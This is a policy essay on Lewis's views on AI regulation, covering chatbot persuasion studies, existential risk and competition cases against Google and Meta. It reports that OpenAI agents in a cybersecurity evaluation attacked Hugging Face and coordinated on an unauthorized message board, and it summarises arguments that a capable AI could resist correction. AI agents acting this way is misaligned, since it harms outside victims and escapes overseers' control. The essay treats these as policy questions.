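The limited evidence from 2024 fits that forecast. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, recalls OpenAI's first report on covert influence campaigns that used its models. None of the five campaigns scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far they had spread. Tadepalli adds that many such operations had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. But OpenAI could report only the campaigns it caught, so readers can learn little from its findings about what else voters saw.

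An experiment on the same election found that AI could be more persuasive than these campaigns suggest. PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions* reports that a chatbot moved US voters' support for a candidate by nearly four points on a 100-point scale in about six minutes, considerably more than a typical video advertisement does. The researchers arranged these conversations, so the results don't show that AI changed votes in the actual campaign. They do point to a risk from chatbots that answer a voter's objections, which Lewis did not discuss in the interview when he talked about false stories and images.

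Later experiments confirmed that AI can be very persuasive in conversation. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found in two survey experiments with 19,145 participants that leading models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled people in four experiments with 6,923 participants. In three of the experiments, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about a nonpolitical topic.

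Elite debaters, who chose the topics and had about eight hours of paid preparation, moved opinion 8.3 points more than the control conversation did. AI moved opinion 4.6 points more than the debaters and 5.9 points more than professional canvassers. In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence and canvassers by about 7 pence.

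AI's main advantage was how much information it supplied. It wrote an average of 294 words per reply, while the debaters wrote 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to human length and speed, it only tied with debaters who had extra coaching. Conversations with more factual claims were more persuasive, whether or not the claims were true, and participants mostly couldn't tell which were false. Lewis had worried that investigators would miss the signs of disinformation, and these results suggest that ordinary readers will too.

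When the researchers followed up five to ten months later, however, AI's effect on participants' opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

AI was also much less persuasive when people had not agreed to a political discussion. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One group used a chatbot that secretly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two used an ordinary chatbot, and one of these groups then had a single openly persuasive conversation.

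Eight weeks of hidden persuasion shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question. The single open conversation shifted them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. A one-point shift from a very popular chatbot could still matter in a close election, but the experiment covered only one policy and does not show that a company could do this across a whole country.

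Campaigns have trouble getting people into the longer conversations. Tadepalli describes one 2026 campaign whose chatbots got replies from only 1.7 percent of the voters they texted. He adds that Republicans paid for about 90 percent of the AI-generated advertising in that year's midterms and still did worse than the polls predicted. The election result is weak evidence, since many things can make polls wrong, but the low reply rate is a real obstacle.

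The low cost of producing false stories therefore matters less than Lewis feared, because such a story does little harm if nobody reads it. His concern about platforms holds up better, since they help determine which stories people see. Developers can also help. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory with AI. The models could strengthen or weaken belief in it, but they became far worse at promoting it when the researchers told them to use only accurate information. One model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote conspiracies. A developer can build that kind of safeguard into a model once and protect people across many applications.

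### Existential risk

Macpherson asked Lewis whether he rejected the idea that generative AI's risks were "existential," or that it could wipe out humans. Lewis did not say yes or no, but he said that some of the warnings were "disingenuous" and meant to raise the value of the companies behind them and make Congress wary of other, basic regulations. He also said that the industry's "fixation with purely speculative harms" should not distract people from the risks of systems already in use.

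These claims are about motives and attention. Lewis did not argue that the danger was small, and he accused only some of the people who warn about it.

Suspicion of the companies remains common. In September 2026, the leaders of three large AI firms appeared to agree that development should slow. Palfrey (2026), in *Holding up more voices in this big week*, welcomed this but took it with "a very big grain of salt." Days later, a commentator in Here & Now's *Opinion writer* (2026) called such appeals an "old ruse."

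This suspicion does not answer critics who want the companies to stop. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) looks back on the book of the same name, in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superhuman AI would kill everyone. They want governments to halt its development, which is unlikely to raise AI companies' valuations. They argue that developers cannot choose exactly what goals an AI system ends up with after training, and that a system much more capable than people could pursue the wrong goals and prevent anyone from correcting it. Regulators usually learn from accidents, but they could not do so here because no one would survive.

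If they are right, Lewis's preference for acting on harms already visible would fail in the most important case. The argument depends on several things that nobody has yet observed, above all an AI that people cannot stop. But a speculative harm can still justify precautions if it would be irreversible. Some precautions, such as testing and securing models before release, would also help with the present harms that Lewis puts first.

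### A harm before release

Yudkowsky and colleagues connect their warning to events in 2026, including a July attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI agents broke into the company's systems during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the agents had coordinated the multi-day attack on an unauthorized message board. AI agents had now worked together to attack an outside company, so at least part of the danger was no longer "purely speculative," although the attack does not show that AI will permanently escape human control.

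The attack is hard to address with rules that apply only to uses of AI. The agents were not part of a consumer product, no deployer had put them into service, and the victim was not a customer. Audits of hiring tools or disclosures to chatbot users would not have prevented it, and data minimization would not have helped.

Lewis goes further on liability. He would hold developers responsible for harm from their systems, which existing law may already allow. According to the Los Angeles Times, California sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. A lawsuit can compensate a victim and make other developers more careful, but it comes after the damage.

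To prevent such attacks, Lewis would need rules for the testing stage, such as requirements to isolate agents from the internet, monitor them and report escapes. These rules would restrict how developers test a technology without banning the technology itself. They are hard to fit into his 2023 rule about specific applications, but they would fit his 2024 call for a regulator with authority over AI's development. A search of news coverage from June 2026 onward found no statement by Lewis on the attack and no newer statement on existential risk, though he may have discussed them elsewhere.

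## How would Lewis keep AI from being controlled by a few companies?

Lewis told Macpherson in 2023 that competition policy should stop AI from strengthening existing technology monopolies or creating new ones. He thought the risk was greater than in the early decades of the internet because private companies were doing most of the work on AI. He supports new competition laws, limits on data collection, and antitrust suits. He has also shown interest in public AI, though more cautiously. Public AI means models or computing resources that public bodies fund, provide or govern and that many people can use.

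### Data, computing power and platforms

In his forum statement that November, Lewis described a feedback loop. A large platform collects data directly from its users and uses it to improve its services. Better services attract more users, who supply more data. Start-ups have few users, so they generally get data from intermediaries. Lewis thought the loop had made the largest companies so dominant that AI developers could hardly avoid using their systems at some point. He also said these companies had a monopoly on computing power, though he used "monopoly" loosely, since several of them compete to rent out that power.

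In his March 2023 testimony, Lewis listed other sources of platform power, and most of them apply to AI. Apple controls a bottleneck when it decides which assistant the iPhone's side button opens. Platforms also combine many products, so Google can put its Gemini model into search, email and phones at once.

The network effects that make social media markets tip to a single company are weaker for chatbots, because a chatbot works just as well if a user's friends prefer a different one. Data or one company's control of the bottlenecks would be more likely to tip a chatbot market.

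### New competition laws

Lewis asked Congress to ban dominant platforms from favoring their own products or discriminating unfairly, as the American Innovation and Choice Online Act (AICOA) and the Open App Markets Act would do. The second bill covers app stores. Under rules like these, Apple could not push a rival chatbot down its App Store rankings to protect Siri.

He also wanted interoperability, which AICOA and another bill, the ACCESS Act, would require. He was thinking of people who dislike a social network's content moderation but stay because their friends are there. For AI, such a rule might let people move their chat history to a rival assistant, or let that assistant set alarms and read messages as easily as the one that came with the phone.

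The European Union already has a rule of the second kind in its Digital Markets Act. Scott Morton (2026), in *Artificial-intelligence competition in Europe*, argues that applying it to AI services would raise the expected return on founding or funding an AI company in Europe. She identifies Apple's phones as the remaining gap. The rule creates a security risk, because an assistant that can read someone's messages can also leak them. Regulators would therefore have to decide which security restrictions are genuine and which just keep rivals out.

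None of these bills had passed when Lewis testified, and he told senators he was disappointed. Macpherson (2026), in *The Google Ad Tech Remedies Matter to You, Too*, reports that senators reintroduced AICOA in June 2026, more than three years after his testimony.

Even if Congress passed all three, they would mainly help AI companies reach customers. A start-up would still have to pay for computing power, and a cloud company could still buy a stake in a promising AI developer.

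### Could privacy law help the largest companies?

Lewis presented a federal privacy law partly as a way to promote competition, though "not a cure-all." Data minimization could weaken the feedback loop by making it harder for a platform to train models for one service on data it collected from another.

But if start-ups depend on intermediaries for data, as Lewis said, a law that restricts data sales could cut off their supply while large platforms go on collecting data from their own users. Large companies can also spread the legal and audit costs of compliance over far more customers. Lewis did not address the possibility that such a law would favor large companies in his statement.

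Public Knowledge raised a similar problem with copyright in its comment on the federal AI Action Plan, where Garcia (2025) argued that making developers buy licenses for training data would drive small businesses and nonprofits out of AI research. Privacy rules may be worth the extra cost because they protect people from harms that copyright licenses do not. But a privacy law would do more for competition if it restricted a company's use of its own users' data as strictly as its use of purchased data. A law that let companies decide for themselves which purposes they could use data for would favor the platforms that people find hardest to leave.

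### What happened in the Google and Meta cases

Lewis told senators in 2023 that the government's suits against Google and Facebook were "well-grounded in facts and law." Courts have since agreed with much of the case against Google but have not broken up either company.

In the first Google case, Judge Amit Mehta ruled in August 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search, largely by paying Apple and others to make it the exclusive default search engine. Public Knowledge's *Google Wants To Hit Pause on Search Remedies*, from early 2026, recounts some of the evidence. In one study, researchers paid people to try Microsoft's Bing for two weeks, and a third of them kept it afterward. In a 2020 internal experiment, Google made its own search results much worse for about three months and lost less than 1 percent of its revenue. That is good evidence for Lewis's view that a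 dominant platform has little reason to improve.

Mehta's remedies also cover AI. According to the Department of Justice, Google may not make exclusive deals to distribute its search engine, Chrome browser, Assistant or Gemini app. It must also give rivals some of its search index and data on how people use search, and let them show its results in their own products.

Public Knowledge had wanted Google to sell Chrome and Android and to stop all payments for default placement, according to its *Google Search Remedies*. Mehta let Google keep paying, but not for exclusivity. ProMarket's *Will GenAI Break Google's Dominance in Search* (2025) explains that he expected AI companies to challenge Google soon and called the amount of money reaching them "astonishing."

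Public Knowledge argues that this restraint gave Google an advantage in AI. By April 2026, Public Knowledge was promoting an article on its home page under the headline "The Google Search Remedies Are Already Failing." Its earlier article gives three main reasons to worry:

- Google uses one crawler, the software that copies web pages, for both search and AI. Publishers can't keep their pages out of its AI without also disappearing from search. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, found that Google could see 3.2 times as much of the web as OpenAI.
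- Google has paid or contracted for Gemini to appear on phones and other devices from Samsung, Motorola and Lenovo, much as it did with search.
- Apple agreed to use Gemini as the basis for Siri, which could bring Google's AI to 2.5 billion devices.

The crawler is the strongest of these, because Google gets the extra data directly from its position in search. The Apple deal is harder to interpret. *Apple-Google AI Deal Brings Competition Policy Questions Into Sharper Focus* (Kshirsagar, 2026) notes that Apple reportedly pays Google about $1 billion a year for Gemini, while Google pays Apple $20 billion for search placement. Apple may simply have wanted the model. Public Knowledge argues that the fee is effectively a discount on Google's search payments, which no other AI company could offer. That would help Google win the deal, but it doesn't prove that Apple would otherwise have chosen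 another company.

Default placement could also restart the feedback loop. Santesteban argues that AI search sessions produce data the system can learn from, and that defaults send this data to Google. If so, Mehta may have allowed the payments just as they were becoming more valuable.

Both sides have appealed. Google argues that it won "fair and square," according to MediaPost's *Google Petitions Appeals Court To Scrap Search Monopoly Verdict*, and that Apple chose it because it was best for users. Government lawyers want the court to stop Google from sharing search revenue with Apple and others, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026). Public Knowledge supported the government in an August brief that also defended the data-sharing order, MLex's *Google's search defaults cut off path rivals needed to grow* (2026) reports.

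The main objection to data sharing is that it rewards companies for relying on a rival's work. The Washington Legal Foundation says in *WLF Asks DC Circuit to Reject Decree That Exceeds the Equitable Bounds* (2026) that the order risks undermining competition and inviting opportunistic lawsuits. Sharing can make rivals lazy, but the court had found that Google's illegal contracts kept them from getting the users they needed to collect such data themselves. The two sides asked for a hearing as early as December 9, 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*.

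The second Google case, on advertising technology, ended similarly. Judge Leonie Brinkema ruled in April 2025 that Google was an illegal monopolist, but in September 2026 she declined to make it sell its ad exchange. In *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper*, Vaheesan (2026) complains that two judges have found that Google broke the law without taking away its "dangerous competitive weapons." He works for the Open Markets Institute, which supported the government in both cases.

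The FTC lost its case against Meta, Facebook's parent company, over Meta's purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp. In October 2026 it was asking an appeals court to revive the suit, according to MediaPost's *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust Case Against Meta* (2026). The dispute is partly about whether "personal social networking" is a separate market. MediaPost's *Meta Fights FTC Bid To Revive Monopoly Charges* (2026) quotes Meta as saying that friends' posts now make up less than 15 percent of what people see in Facebook's feed and 5 percent on Instagram. If people mostly watch strangers' videos on these apps, Meta also competes with TikTok and YouTube.

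That complicates Lewis's claim that these markets tip to one company, because a market that has tipped can still change. But it also supports his doubts about relying on antitrust alone, since the FTC sued in 2020 and the business changed while the case was going on. Macpherson draws a similar lesson from the Google cases. She says they show how "slow and uncertain" litigation can be, and she again calls for AICOA and a digital regulator.

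### Does data decide who leads in AI?

The AI market has not developed quite as Lewis's feedback loop would suggest. Anthropic and OpenAI compete with Google to build the most advanced models, but neither began with a search engine, a social network or an online store. They could train their early models largely on public web pages and other material that did not come from their own users.

User data does not seem to have been decisive since then either. Public Knowledge cites figures from the search case's 2025 remedies trial showing that OpenAI had about 85 percent of US users of AI services, Gemini 7 percent and Claude 3 percent. If having more users reliably led to better models, Anthropic should have fallen far behind. The figures may understate how much user data Anthropic has, because many of its customers are businesses, but they are hard to reconcile with a simple version of the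 loop.

They are also awkward for Public Knowledge, which uses them to show that the market was "genuinely competitive," because a company with 85 percent of users would normally worry antitrust enforcers. The group argues more convincingly that positions could still change. Ramzanali and Thayer note that OpenAI's chief executive declared a "code red" in late 2025 after Google released Gemini 3. They attribute Google's strength in AI to its cash, computing power and data, all of which they trace to its search monopoly.

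The evidence on money and computing power best supports Lewis's worry about concentration. Stucke (2025), in *AI Antitrust and the Marketplace of Ideas*, observes that many leading language models belong to the large data companies or have ties to them. Microsoft has invested billions of dollars in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have each invested billions in Anthropic. These investors also sell computing power to the companies they back. Google therefore stands to profit from the success of Anthropic, its competitor.

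AI developers keep some independence despite these ties. Anthropic, for example, buys computing power from both Amazon and Google, which gives it some bargaining power with each. But a new company without a rich partner would struggle to pay for the same computing power. Lewis's 2023 remedies do little about this. Privacy law affects data, AICOA affects how platforms treat their rivals, and antitrust enforcers would have to show that a particular investment harmed competition.

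### Public AI

Public AI would address the shortage of computing power more directly. In 2023, Lewis asked only that researchers "continue to study" a public resource that could provide fair access and compete with the largest companies, but his colleagues soon called for more than study.

In May 2024, Public Knowledge responded to the "Shadow Report," in which civil-society groups criticized the Senate's AI roadmap. Public Knowledge wanted the government to build on the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) to develop publicly accountable AI systems that compete with private ones. NAIRR is a federal program that gives researchers access to computing power, data and models. Public Knowledge said this would not be a substitute for antitrust enforcement.

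A more detailed plan followed that August in a white paper from the Public AI Network (2024). Public Knowledge hosts a copy on its website, but the paper is not its official policy. Garcia is one of eight named authors, who also include people from Metagov, the Aspen Institute and Chatham House, and it carries a disclaimer that it does not represent their institutions' views. However, the AI Action Plan comment that Garcia wrote and submitted for Public Knowledge in March 2025 cites the white paper and adopts many of its ideas. Lewis may well agree with these ideas, but his 2023 request was much more modest.

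The white paper proposes three kinds of public project. Governments could provide resources for building AI, such as computing power and datasets. They could also run complete services, such as a public chatbot, or build tools that companies neglect, such as a free medical adviser. Garcia's comment focuses on the resources. He wants computing centers at national laboratories and universities, and perhaps smaller ones at schools and libraries. The Library of Congress could curate data, and federal agencies could build models and release them openly. He also wants to open public computing power to entrepreneurs, small businesses and individuals, whereas NAIRR serves researchers.

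**Who would pay.** Garcia wants the federal government to invest directly instead of subsidizing private data centers. Under the white paper's proposal, governments could cover the initial cost, with help from philanthropy or companies if these funders could not take control, and user fees could cover running costs. *If open source is to win, it must go public* (Tan, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) explains that giving models away is not enough, because somebody still has to supply the computers to run a free model, adapt it and oversee its use. The white paper adds that when public developers release models without having computers to run them, private hosting companies make the profit.

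**Who would govern it.** The white paper says the public must have ultimate control but leaves the method open, suggesting public institutions, regulators, data trusts or citizens' assemblies. It praises the BBC, which has a public mission and some independence from the government. It does not say who would decide if, for example, a citizens' assembly and the agency paying for a model disagreed.

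NAIRR is the closest the United States has come to this at the national level. It began in 2024 as a pilot planned for two years, with resources from government and outside contributors. Garcia asked the administration to support the CREATE AI Act, a bipartisan bill to make NAIRR permanent, and called that a starting point. In 2025 the National Science Foundation, which leads the pilot, invited proposals for a center to run a longer-term version. The center would make NAIRR more durable, but NAIRR would still be a research program, not a public competitor to ChatGPT.

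### Cost, pace and political control

Public AI would be expensive. The federal task force that designed NAIRR estimated its cost at $2.6 billion over six years. Garcia notes that leading AI firms spend billions on their own data centers. He compares public AI to rural electrification and the interstate highways, which helped businesses of every size. Unlike highways, which last for decades, AI chips become outdated within a few years, so the government would have to keep buying them.

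In *The National Security Case for Public AI*, a critique of the Vanderbilt paper of the same name, Lockwood argues that the public sector cannot build its own version of the AI industry without private partners. He is probably right about the most advanced models. The Vanderbilt paper allows for such partnerships, and a modest public program could still help a university or a small company that needs far less computing power. But it would do little to "compete with the largest companies," which was part of the reason Lewis gave for studying the idea.

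A public model could also be out of date before an agency finished buying the equipment to train it. Supporters answer that the government needs more expertise of its own. Harvard's Ash Center recommends recruiting technical staff and training existing civil servants so that agencies depend less on contractors. Datasets and computing centers are also safer investments than a single model, because researchers can use them for later projects.

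Political control is the hardest objection to answer. A government that owned a popular chatbot could pressure its developers to favor the president's views or avoid embarrassing subjects. The Ash Center calls for political oversight and public participation, but political oversight is little protection against pressure from politicians. Spreading public AI among states, universities and national laboratories would help more, as would publishing the models. A president might force a federal laboratory to change its chatbot, but would find it much harder to change the copies that universities were already running.
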